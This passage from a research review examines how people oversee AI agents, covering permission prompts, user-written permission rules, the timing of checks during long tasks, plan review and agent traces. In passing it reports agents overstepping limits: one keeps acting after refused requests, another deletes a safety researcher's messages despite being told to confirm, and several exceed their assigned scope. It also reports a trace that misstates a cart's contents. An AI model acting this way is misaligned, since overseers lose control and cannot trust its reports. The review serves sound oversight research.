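They argue that a programmer using an agent has to finish a task and also judge each step the agent takes towards it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can study them, so the programmer relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does work the programmer used to do, the programmer gets less practice, loses track of the current state of the project, and is badly prepared when a rare, serious fault needs expert attention. Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

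Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a sign that an AI system has done well, and train later versions accordingly. If tired operators approve whatever comes with a confident summary, training will favour confident summaries, even if nobody intends it, and these will make later faults harder to notice. The paper presents the loop as a risk, not as something researchers have observed in agents.

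The evidence is stronger for lost attention than for lost skill. A drop from 17% to 5% within a session fits lost attention, and a night's sleep might reverse it. Much of the paper's evidence for lasting decline comes from developers' own reports and from research on other activities, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A direct test would ask programmers to find planted faults before and after several months of supervising an agent, and compare them with programmers who had kept writing code themselves.

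The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. It replies that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Usage data offer some support for adaptation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. They may have replaced step-by-step approval with supervision that suits them better, though the figures do not measure whether they interrupted at the right moments.

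Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi agree that clearer explanations and better logs are needed, but doubt that these would solve the problem, since explanations can be wrong and a worn-out operator may not read them. They also doubt that training agents on human preferences could make oversight unnecessary, since those preferences would come from the same worn-out people. Their remedies therefore involve both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them.

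| Kind of remedy | Examples |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Operators write down their own decision before they see the agent's |
| Fewer and better-chosen decisions | The agent acts freely within set limits; software checks what needs no judgement; operators review related actions together |
| Monitoring of the review itself | Managers plant known errors and watch for reviews that get faster while approvals stay high |
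| Training | Operators regularly do the task without AI |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| Job design | Overseers have the right expertise, do not benefit from approving, and face no targets for volume |

Breaks and rotation can at best make operators perform as well as fresh ones. In the tester study, that meant catching 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 5%, which gives a rough idea of the possible improvement. Most dangerous commands would still get through, so larger gains would have to come from reducing the number of prompts and making each one easier to judge.

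The paper describes drawbacks to several of the remedies. People tend to dislike designs that force them to think before accepting a machine's suggestion. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and a firm could misuse the data to judge their performance. Reviewers who know the firm measures their reading time can also leave a prompt open without reading it.

Auto mode applies one of these remedies by using software to spare people hundreds of routine decisions. But it also takes away their practice at judging commands. When the classifier blocks an action for the third time in a row and a person has to decide, that person may not have examined a command for weeks. A firm could test how well its programmers handle this by occasionally showing them a harmless imitation of a dangerous command at that point.

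## Permission rules set in advance: a test with everyday users

Many Claude Code users write rules that let some commands run without a permission prompt. With such rules, a person could judge each kind of action once and carefully, at a calmer moment before the task starts rather than in the middle of it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents offer a choice between constant permission requests and an AI guardrail that users cannot always control. Rules set in advance might also spare people that choice.

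In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such rules protect everyday users. Yan registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main data collection. In August 2026, 113 US adults from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Those who wrote their own rules stopped less overreach than those who approved every action.

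### One simulated day, three designs

The assistant took 18 scripted actions to sort the participant's inbox and calendar, get them to the airport and finish their trip plans. The task required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old work timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages, and posting publicly that the user was travelling. All participants saw the same plain-language descriptions, but the designs differed in who decided and when.

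- **Approve everything:** the participant allowed or denied each of the 18 actions.
- **Model review:** a language model had judged every action before the study began. Eight actions ran automatically, and the participant decided the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five required actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

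### Fewer prompts but weaker protection

| | Approve everything | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules (seconds) | 142.1 | 120.0 | 128.8 |

In the adjusted comparison, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with model review (3.2 to 25.8), but only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants completed 94.1% of the required actions when asked to approve every action and 96.9% with model review. Completion stayed high with standing rules, though "never" rules blocked 11 required actions.

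With standing rules, there were about seven fewer prompts per person, but "allow" and "never" rules accounted for only about two of these. The other five came from actions outside the four categories, which would have run whatever rules a person wrote.

The time saved was small too. People with standing rules spent about 98 seconds answering prompts and roughly 31 seconds writing the rules, while those who approved everything spent 142 seconds answering prompts. The 13-second difference could easily be due to chance. Yan expects the savings to add up over more days, since people write the rules only once.

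Yan had predicted that standing rules would save time and that they would match participants' earlier stated preferences better than model review did, but neither prediction held. Participants reported feeling a high degree of control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

### Most rules postponed the decision

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Sixteen of the 35 chose it for all four categories.

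| Kind of action | Required actions | Overreach actions | "Ask" | "Allow" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending money | 1 | 2 | 31 | 1 | 3 |
| Sending or publishing | 3 | 2 | 31 | 2 | 2 |
| Deleting | 2 | 1 | 29 | 5 | 1 |
| Reading private information | 0 | 2 | 23 | 2 | 10 |

Together, the 35 rule writers faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 of them, and "allow" rules let 15 run. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to a prompt, where people approved 133. People therefore manually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

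The popularity of "ask" explains why the rules added little protection, but not why the rule writers did worse than the approve-everything group. An "ask" rule leads to the same kind of prompt that group saw. If the rule writers had approved each overreach action at that group's rate, they would have blocked about 61% overall, slightly more than that group did. They approved 67% of the overreach actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the approve-everything group.

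Some of this gap could arise because cautious people who chose "never" were not prompted, which left the decisions to more trusting participants. But even when every action that skipped the prompt counts as not approved by hand, the rule writers approved 54% of all overreach, still well above 40%. Fatigue is also an unlikely cause, because the rule writers saw fewer prompts and spent slightly longer on each, about 9 seconds instead of 8.

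Perhaps people who had just written rules felt they had already set their limits, and saw each later prompt as a routine check. Yan's data are not enough to test this. A follow-up study could give half the participants ready-made "ask" rules and test whether they approve prompts less often than people who chose the same rules themselves.

### Why so few people chose "never"

Three of the four categories included both actions that a request required and actions that overreached. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the lounge pass, but also the ride to the airport. Before the day began, Yan asked everyone about two examples in each category. For spending, sending and deleting, one example was part of a request and the other was something the assistant would add unprompted. The rule writers answered the two examples differently in 66 of 140 cases, and in 53 of those they chose an "ask"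 rule. Many rule writers probably cared most about whether they had requested the action, but a rule that covers all spending or all deleting can't make that distinction.

People also hesitated to set a fixed rule when their views were firm. In 22 cases they had answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11. Every private-information action in the study was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no legitimate actions, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask". That was reasonable because they did not know what would come up that day.

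However, keeping it open let the rule writers approve overreach actions of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. They received prompts for 56 such actions and approved 24. Yan describes the problem as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule.

Other surveys also find that people want the final say. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about everyday tasks for AI agents. Many would let the agent do much of the work as long as a person stayed involved or kept final authority. In Salerno and colleagues' survey of software practitioners, 22.4% refused blanket permissions and preferred to be asked each time.

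Specific questions seem to make lasting decisions easier. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked 203 people to decide whether an assistant could share particular data to answer a particular query. They could make each answer permanent or ask to decide again next time. On average they chose "always" for 33.8% of decisions and "never" for 10.7%, so about 45% were permanent, compared with 19% of the rules in Yan's study. But their decisions weren't always good, and they shared unnecessary data much more often than they withheld necessary data.

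### Error or unstated preference?

Approval varied widely between the seven overreach actions. Among people asked about the call to the airport, 88.2% approved it in the approve-everything group, 84.1% with model review and 100% with an "ask" rule. For the public travel post, the figures were 20.6%, 29.5% and 48.4%. A call to confirm a flight looks like help the user forgot to request, while a public post can reveal to strangers that the user's home is empty.

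Yan separates task authorization (whether the task required the action) from personal preference (whether the person wants the assistant to do it). The overreach score uses only task authorization, but the instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant and did not tell participants to keep it strictly to its task. Someone who approved the insurance may have wanted insurance, so "overreach blocked" may not measure how often participants caught overreach.

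Researchers use different standards to judge whether an agent has exceeded its task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, argue that exceeding the assigned scope is a failure even if no harm follows. In their example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. It removes nothing important, but she had asked only for suggestions. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use a looser standard, which is what a reasonable user would expect. The airport call hardly counts as overreach by that standard, since nearly everyone approved it.

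Leaving the call out of Yan's results raises the share of overreach blocked to about 68% for approving everything, 60% for model review and 45% for standing rules, but the order stays the same and standing rules still block the least.

At least some approvals seem to have depended on the design rather than on what people wanted. Random assignment should produce groups with similar tastes, yet people approved the travel post more than twice as often with the "ask" prompts as with the approve-everything prompts.

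People also mistakenly approve actions that a user has ruled out. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, participants reviewed requests made under explicit restrictions, such as sending an auditor only summary totals. Participants who saw just a short description approved 55% of the forbidden actions. Those who saw the restriction, the exact request and a log of earlier steps still approved 32.5%.

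Yan could have tested the two explanations more directly by using participants' answers on the last screen, which listed the actions that had run and let them mark each one "Fine with it" or "Not what I wanted". The paper does not report those answers.

Whichever explanation is right, asking a real person offers less protection than asking one who always refuses overreach. Zhang and colleagues found that agents exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs when they consulted the user before finishing the task, and in 21.6% when they did not. But their user was a simulation that refused every out-of-scope proposal, whereas the real people in Yan's study approved between 40% and 67% of the overreach they were asked about.

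### How far the result holds

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group, which was small. The result also held without these later recruits. In the initial randomized sample, which had only 16 rule writers, standing rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than approving everything (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2) and 19.0 points less than model review (4.4 to 33.5).

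The uneven sizes of the initial groups are a bigger worry. The group that approved everything had 34 people, the model-review group had 44 and the standing-rules group had 16. If each person had been equally likely to get any design, a split this uneven would happen by chance in fewer than one in 500 studies. More people may have dropped out of the standing-rules group before finishing. If the most careful ones left, the rules would look less protective than they are.

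Participants also had no real money or private messages at stake, and the whole session took about 11 minutes. Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, probably a far higher share than a user would meet on an ordinary day. One person planned, analysed and wrote up the study. Preregistration and published materials reduce the room for bias, but a replication by a second team with its own list of actions would be a stronger check. The analysis of how actions passed through the rules was exploratory, not preregistered.

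Model review had an advantage that a real product might not have. Its decisions were fixed in advance and flagged all seven overreach actions, whereas Claude Code's classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. If Yan's model had missed two of the seven and people had blocked the rest at the same rate, the share blocked would have fallen from 53.9% to about 38.5%, slightly below the share under standing rules. The study therefore doesn't test how reliably a model chooses what to ask people about, only how they answer when the questions are well chosen.

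### When "never" is better than "ask"

Yan advises designers not to treat "ask" as a neutral, cautious middle option. It postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, while "never" settles it in advance.

"Never" is not always the better choice, because it also blocks actions the user needs. As before, p is the chance that an action is wrong, h the catch rate, L the loss from a wrong action and B the cost of blocking a right one. Under "ask", the expected loss comes mainly from wrong actions that the person approves. Under "never", it comes from the right actions that cannot run. Leaving aside the time spent on prompts and the right actions that people mistakenly deny, both of which count against "ask", "never" is better when

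p·(1−h)·L > (1−p)·B

In Yan's simulated day, every action involving private information was overreach (p = 1), so "never" was clearly better. Two of the three spending actions were overreach, and people with an "ask" rule blocked 39% of those two. At these rates, "never" is better for spending only if an unwanted purchase does more than about 80% as much harm as a missed ride to the airport. The unwanted insurance costs $12, while a missed ride could mean a missed flight, so "ask" was the better rule for spending despite the low catch rate.

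Narrower rules would make this trade-off easier. Yan suggests that after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could offer an "allow" rule for that person and keep asking about new recipients. It could also show users which actions would trigger prompts before they choose "ask". The experiment tested neither idea, and Salerno and colleagues warn that past approvals may reflect fatigue.

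A "never" rule also needs software that recognises every action it covers. Yan built a prototype in which a language model sorts an agent's tools into categories by reading their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the prototype failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and stopped 4% of the tools outside it. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools from 14% to 11%, but raised the rate of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

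An agent may also try to get around a refusal. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on. The practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limits. A rule against deleting anything blocks more of these workarounds than refusing a single command does, provided that software enforces the rule. An agent may not follow an instruction that is only typed to it. One agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's inbox even though it had been told to confirm before acting.

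## Checking the plan, the steps or the result: when to ask during a long task

Permission rules specify which kinds of action need a person's approval, but not when someone should check a long task whose steps seem harmless and may still add up to the wrong result. Suppose an agent takes twelve steps to edit a photograph and outlines the wrong object in step 2. A person who checks every step finds the mistake at once but spends time on the steps that went well. If they check only the finished picture, they may have to search for the mistake and then wait while the agent repeats steps 2 to 12.

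Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat when to check as a scheduling problem and look for the set of checks that takes the least time. They tried nine agent products and found that most ran a task from start to finish without asking whether the work so far was right.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

To see how people deal with an agent's mistakes, the researchers watched eight people use three commercial agents for five tasks each, such as filling an online cart with pizza ingredients or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same sequence:

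- **Confirm:** they compared the final screen with what they had asked for.
- **Diagnose:** if it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one.
- **Correct:** they told the agent how to fix that step.
- **Redo:** they waited while the agent repeated the work from there.

All 40 trials included a confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis and 33 to a correction. In five trials, people missed an error. Three of these involved the cooking game *Overcooked*, where people saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to recover from it.

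Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. Being able to interrupt the agent at any time didn't solve the problem for most of them, because they still didn't know when to look.

### The expected-time formula

The model turns this sequence into a calculation under four stated assumptions: results are clearly right or wrong; the user doesn't know the task well and so reviews the steps in order; an uncorrected error spoils the steps after it; and once the user approves a step, everything before it counts as correct.

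The model also needs five quantities: the chance *a* that the agent gets a step right, and the times for confirming a result (t_confirm), inspecting one step during diagnosis (t_diagnose), explaining a correction (t_correct) and repeating one step (t_redo). All five can vary from step to step. When they are the same for every step, the expected time from an approved step i, if the next check comes after step j, is:

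T(i, j) = t_confirm + a^(j−i)·V(j) + Σ a^(m−i−1)·(1−a)·[(m−i)·t_diagnose + t_correct + (j−m+1)·t_redo + V(m−1)]

The sum covers every step m from i+1 to j at which the first error could occur. V(k) is the expected remaining time after approval of step k if the later checks are placed optimally. It is the smallest T(k, j) over all possible next checks j, and is zero after the last step is approved.

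Each check requires one confirmation from the user. If all the steps since the last check are right, which has probability a^(j−i), the task continues from step j. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction, and the agent repeats steps m to j. The repeated steps can also fail, so the task then continues from step m−1, the last step known to be right.

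The correction time doesn't affect which schedule is best, since someone has to correct every error no matter when it is found. The formula omits the agent's first pass through the steps because that pass takes equally long under every schedule.

### Six steps, worked through

For example, an agent might have a six-step task and get each step right 90% of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step 3 seconds and repeating a step 10 seconds, the times Zhou and colleagues use in a simulation of photo editing. This example assumes that correction takes no time.

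The calculation works backward from the last step. With only step 6 left, V(5) = 10 + 0.1·(3 + 10 + V(5)), so V(5) is 12.56 seconds. With two steps left, checking once after both takes 16.52 seconds on average and checking after each takes 25.11, so V(4) is 16.52. A single check at the end is also fastest with three, four and five steps left, where the expected times are 21.87, 28.57 and 36.60 seconds.

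With all six steps left, a single check at the end takes 45.94 seconds. Checking after step 3 is slightly better:

T(0, 3) = 10 + 0.729·21.87 + 0.1·(3 + 30 + 43.03) + 0.09·(6 + 20 + 36.60) + 0.081·(9 + 10 + 28.57) = 43.03

The answer, 43.03, also appears on the right-hand side because the user must start over after an error in step 1. The best schedule is therefore to check after steps 3 and 6. This saves only about 3 seconds compared with checking at the end, while the agent's first pass takes another 60 seconds. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of accuracy, with times in seconds.

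| Chance that a step is right | Check every step | Check only at the end | Best schedule | Time with the best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 119.1 | 142.6 | After steps 2, 4 and 6 | 103.6 |
| 80% | 94.5 | 88.9 | After steps 3 and 6 | 72.1 |
| 90% | 75.3 | 45.9 | After steps 3 and 6 | 43.0 |
| 95% | 67.3 | 27.3 | Only after step 6 | 27.3 |

For a long task with a low error rate, the formula comes close to a simpler rule:

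steps between checks ≈ √(2·t_confirm / ((1−a)·(t_diagnose + t_redo)))

With the times above, the rule gives about 4 steps between checks when the agent gets one step in ten wrong, and about 12 when it gets one in a hundred wrong. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore take only about three times as many steps between checks.

The paper's simulation of a 16-step task shows the same trend. Its schedule has a check after nearly every step when accuracy is 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when accuracy is 99%. However, solving the printed formula with the same times gives a check about every second step at 70%. When four steps in the middle are much less reliable, the checks cluster around them.

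Another simulation compared the model's schedule with checks at random steps. Too few random checks meant redoing long stretches of work, and too many wasted time on confirmation. At the best frequency, random checks were only slightly slower than the model's schedule. When steps are similar, a designer can get most of the schedule's benefit by choosing roughly the right number of checks.

### The experiment with 48 people

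Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent twice in each of three domains, once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The two trials in each domain had different content but an error at the same point. A seventh trial had no error, so that people would not expect one every time.

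| Domain | Steps | Assumed accuracy per step | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.44% |
| Photo editing | 12 | 91% | 7.46% |
| *Overcooked* | 16 | 93% | 15.64% |

Overall, the average time fell by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to review. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and time spent repeating steps by 22%.

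The saving came almost entirely from early errors. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for middle ones, but added 4.5% for late ones. The 13.54% saving therefore depends on where the researchers placed the errors and on every compared trial having one. At the assumed accuracies, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks in those runs only add time.

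Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end and 2 had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. Some wanted fewer checks on tasks they thought were trivial, such as shopping, but the agent made the most errors per step on shopping tasks.

The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, but six trials of average length would take nearly 25. Presumably some of the agent's running time was added in the calculation and participants did not wait through it. If so, they felt less of the delay than the results suggest. The experiment also had no group that checked every step, so the evidence that the schedule beats constant checking comes from simulation.

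The assumed error rates come from older agents. Zhou and colleagues estimated them from their own early runs and compared them with benchmark results for models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which completed 30% to 60% of long tasks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so under the same formula, a single check at the end would now often be best for tasks of 8 to 16 steps. But people also give newer agents longer tasks, and with 200 steps and an accuracy of 99%, the best interval between checks is still about 12 steps.

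### When a check misses the error

A bigger weakness is that the formula assumes people catch every error. In the researchers' preliminary study, people failed to identify the error in five of 40 trials. If someone approves step 3 although step 2 was wrong, the schedule treats both as correct, and a later search for the mistake starts in the wrong place.

It is unclear whether this favours more checks or fewer. Checking three steps is easier than checking twelve, and a reviewer who misses an error may catch it at the next check. But frequent checks may habituate reviewers, as permission prompts seem to have done to the Claude Code testers.

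The formula also counts only time. The agent can repeat a photo edit, but it cannot take back an email or restore a permanently deleted file. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. In the refund example, an efficient schedule might put the next check two steps after the agent sends the email, when a veto can no longer prevent the promise.

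### Checking the plan first

An agent can also show its plan before it does anything. In principle, mistakes are easiest to fix at this point, because no work has to be redone. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well ordinary users find mistakes in a plan. In the study, 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than current ones, for six everyday tasks in a simulation.

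The experiment had four groups. One could change nothing, one could edit the plan, one could approve or change each step as the agent carried it out, and one could do both. Three of the tasks came with correct plans and three with flawed ones. The table shows how often the final result was right, averaged from the published figures for each task.

| What people could change | Tasks with flawed plans | Tasks with correct plans | All tasks |
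|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% | 66% | 54% |
| The plan | 37% | 57% | 47% |
| The steps | 38% | 68% | 53% |
| Both | 47% | 65% | 56% |

The overall differences were not statistically significant, but some tasks show how involvement helped or hurt. In one, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions under one main step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per main step, so it never made the second. Nobody who had to accept this plan got the right result, and only 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did, although a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

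Letting people edit the plan lowered the success rate when the plan was already correct. In a task about setting alarms, the assistant succeeded for 95% and 89% of people in the two groups that could not edit the plan, and for 75% and 82% in the two that could. People can't improve a correct plan, but they can remove a detail the agent needs. Deleting was the most common of the three editing tools the researchers counted, with 394 uses, compared with 183 for adding a step and 126 for splitting one.

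Approving the steps helped most when the agent made a visible mistake while carrying out a good plan. For a trip to Japan, for example, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that did not match the request. People who could intervene at that point got the right result 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not, though most still ended up with the wrong trip.

### Trusting a plausible plan

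He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. In the two groups that could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of people trusted each flawed plan. The researchers counted trust as well placed if someone trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. By this measure, all four groups scored about 50% on average. Since half of the plans were correct, someone who trusted every plan without reading it would also score 50%.

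The researchers suggest that the plans looked convincing because they were well organised and covered most of the request. The currency plan contains no false statements and includes both of the requested transactions. Only someone who knows how the software turns a plan into actions would notice the fault. People who had just read and edited a plan were no better at judging it, and being involved made the work more demanding.

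These results may exaggerate the problem for current agents, which don't usually limit a step to one action. Participants also could not return to the plan once the agent had started. All three flawed plans were for tasks the researchers had classed as risky, so we can't separate the effect of a bad plan from that of higher stakes.

Approving a good plan does not guarantee a correct result. Of 717 cases in which the plan had the highest quality rating, 235 still ended with a wrong result. Most of these failures happened because the agent entered a wrong detail or could not produce a valid action. A person who reviews only the plan could not stop them.

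Professional developers also read plans less closely than they could. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or went straight through the review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Reading a plan quickly can be sensible when the work is easy to repeat, but another participant said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes later.

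Claude Code users reject plans far more often than they reject single commands, but their objections may miss a plan's most serious fault. Felder and colleagues built a tool that separates out a plan's assumptions and lets developers attach comments and tests to particular parts. In a comparison with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, 16 developers using the tool made more of their changes to what the software should do and how to verify it. They felt more in control, but their reviews took longer. The extra minutes could easily be worthwhile for an unfamiliar or expensive task, but probably not for a small change that the agent can redo in seconds.

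### Predicting when a person will step in

A fixed schedule has the same checks whether the agent is filling in a simple form or choosing between two similar products. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a particular user would want to intervene. They recorded 400 sessions, with 20 people each using a web agent for 20 tasks. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to state preferences they had left out of the request, and to help with web pages the agent couldn't handle.

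The researchers trained language models on these sessions to predict, before each action, whether the user would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of the test steps, the same accuracy as a program that never predicts an intervention, because users intervened in only about one step in seven. The reported improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points is relative to the same models before training, which were far less accurate than such a program.

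The test set had 251 steps, and users intervened in 37 of them. The published scores imply that the best model predicted 8 of these interventions, missed the other 29 (nearly four out of five) and raised 8 false alarms. This was better than chance, since 16 prompts at random steps would have matched only two or three interventions.

Guo and colleagues then built the predictions into a browser extension and had 16 people rate it. Average ratings were 36.8% higher than for the earlier agent. The comparison was not randomised, because the earlier ratings came from the first 20 participants, only four of whom returned. The earlier agent had also asked for confirmation far more often, so people may simply have liked having fewer prompts. The ratings covered matters such as control, effort and perceived speed, and don't show whether people caught more of the agent's mistakes.

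Predicting interventions is also different from predicting errors. If users routinely overlook a certain kind of mistake, the training data will label those moments as needing no prompt. The researchers excluded users who never intervened, since there was nothing to predict for them, but some of those users may have needed prompts the most.

### A schedule or a prediction?

No experiment has compared the two approaches directly. Zhou and colleagues compared their schedule with a single check at the end, and Guo and colleagues compared their predictions with an agent that asked more often. The first study measured time and the second measured opinions, so comparing 13.54% with 36.8% does not show which approach is better.

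A scheduled check covers all the work since the previous one, so it doesn't need to fall on the exact step that went wrong. If a prediction misses a step that needs checking, nobody looks at that step until something else prompts them to. But a prediction can come before the action, when a veto can still prevent the whole loss. It can also pick out a choice that depends on taste, such as a brand of toothpaste, which doesn't fit the schedule's division of results into right and wrong.

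Developers seem to want checks tied to events. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mainly when the agent departed from the task's purpose, scope or direction. They wanted it to pause at the same points, but agents rarely do. In the real coding sessions in *SWE-chat*, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users objected to the result after about 46% of prompts, so much of the correction still happens after the agent has finished.

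*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) gives some evidence that checks at carefully chosen points help. It describes an agent that does machine-learning research in 23 stages, from choosing a topic to writing a paper. The researchers ran it on ten topics with different amounts of human guidance and counted the papers that scored at least 5 out of 10.

| When guidance came | Valid papers | Papers scoring 5 or more |
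|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 2 |
| At six important decisions | 8 | 7 |
| At every stage | 10 | 5 |

The paper attributes constant oversight's weaker result to approvals at unimportant stages, which added nothing useful. But the guidance was scripted, so the experiment could not measure human fatigue or attention. With ten topics, the difference between seven good papers and five could easily be chance. The comparison with no guidance is more convincing, though it measures the value of expert advice as well as its timing.

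Designers could also combine the two methods. The formula allows a different accuracy for each step, so a program that estimated the risk of the next action could move the next check earlier or later. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype coding agent that uses a developer's approvals and corrections to learn when to ask, and proposes adding Zhou and colleagues' schedule to the learned rules. However, the risk estimates would have to describe the agent's errors, and past approvals are a poor substitute because they may reflect the developer's fatigue.

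## What the operator is shown: studies of agent traces

A well-timed check is of little use if the operator can't tell from the screen what went wrong. Most agents provide a trace of their work, and several teams have tested how well people can use these traces to find errors.

Much of this research concerns computer-use agents, which operate a web browser and other programs much as a person would. In Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, for example, the operator first sees a plan and can edit it. While the agent works, one panel lists each action in words, with a summary for each group of actions. Another panel shows the live browser and a series of screenshots, and clicking an action opens the matching screenshot. The final answer appears at the end.

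The plan, descriptions, summaries and final answer are the agent's own account. The screenshots are independent evidence, because they show what a website displayed regardless of what the agent wrote. An operator who has to approve an action in advance also needs to know its predicted effect, such as which files will change.

### One wrong number in a reasonable process

Suppose a family with two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. They ask an agent how much annual passes would save compared with daily tickets. The agent finds that the passes cost $250 in total, an adult ticket costs $35 and toddlers get in free (prices in this example are illustrative). It can't find the price for the older child, so it assumes $15. It does the arithmetic correctly and reports a saving of $90. If the child's ticket really costs $25, the family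 would save $130. Nearly every step in the trace is what a careful person would have done, and the one guess is easy to overlook.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for the aquarium task and two other tasks at the same time. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task ended with a wrong answer. The most common error was that the agent estimated the child's price, which happened in six attempts. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

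The agent also usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, although residents have separate prices. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Users know where they live, but that knowledge helps only if something prompts them to use it, and a list of the agent's actions doesn't include the box it left unticked.

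People did better when the agent added a pizza to an online cart, with one wrong result in nine attempts. In that attempt, the user had asked for two extra items. The agent's trace reported three items in the cart, and the user believed it even though the browser showed only two.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive. Many concentrated on the final answer and looked further only if something seemed wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) measured how much of a trace a reviewer needs. Across 96 web-agent runs, the average run had about 12 steps, only three of which mattered for checking the answer.

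### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

In the second Magentic-UI study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, reviewed finished tasks with three shorter displays. The researchers prepared these by hand:

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions appear as boxes joined by arrows.
- **Citation:** a short text justifies the answer, and clicking on its underlined phrases opens the relevant screenshots.
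- **Specification:** a checklist shows the requirements the answer must meet, followed by the assumptions the agent made.

The full trace was always available too.

| Display | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 |

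The specification had the best results but took the longest. But each display had its own three tasks, so the errors shown with the specification may have been easier to find. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six judgements out of 23.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart of the aquarium task might show the agent looking up the passes and tickets and comparing the totals, which is a sensible process even if one of the prices is a guess. A specification can list the guess as an assumption, which gives the user a better chance of questioning it.

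But some participants found the checklist hard to judge without knowing what the agent had done. They went back to the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

### Faster and more confident, but not more accurate

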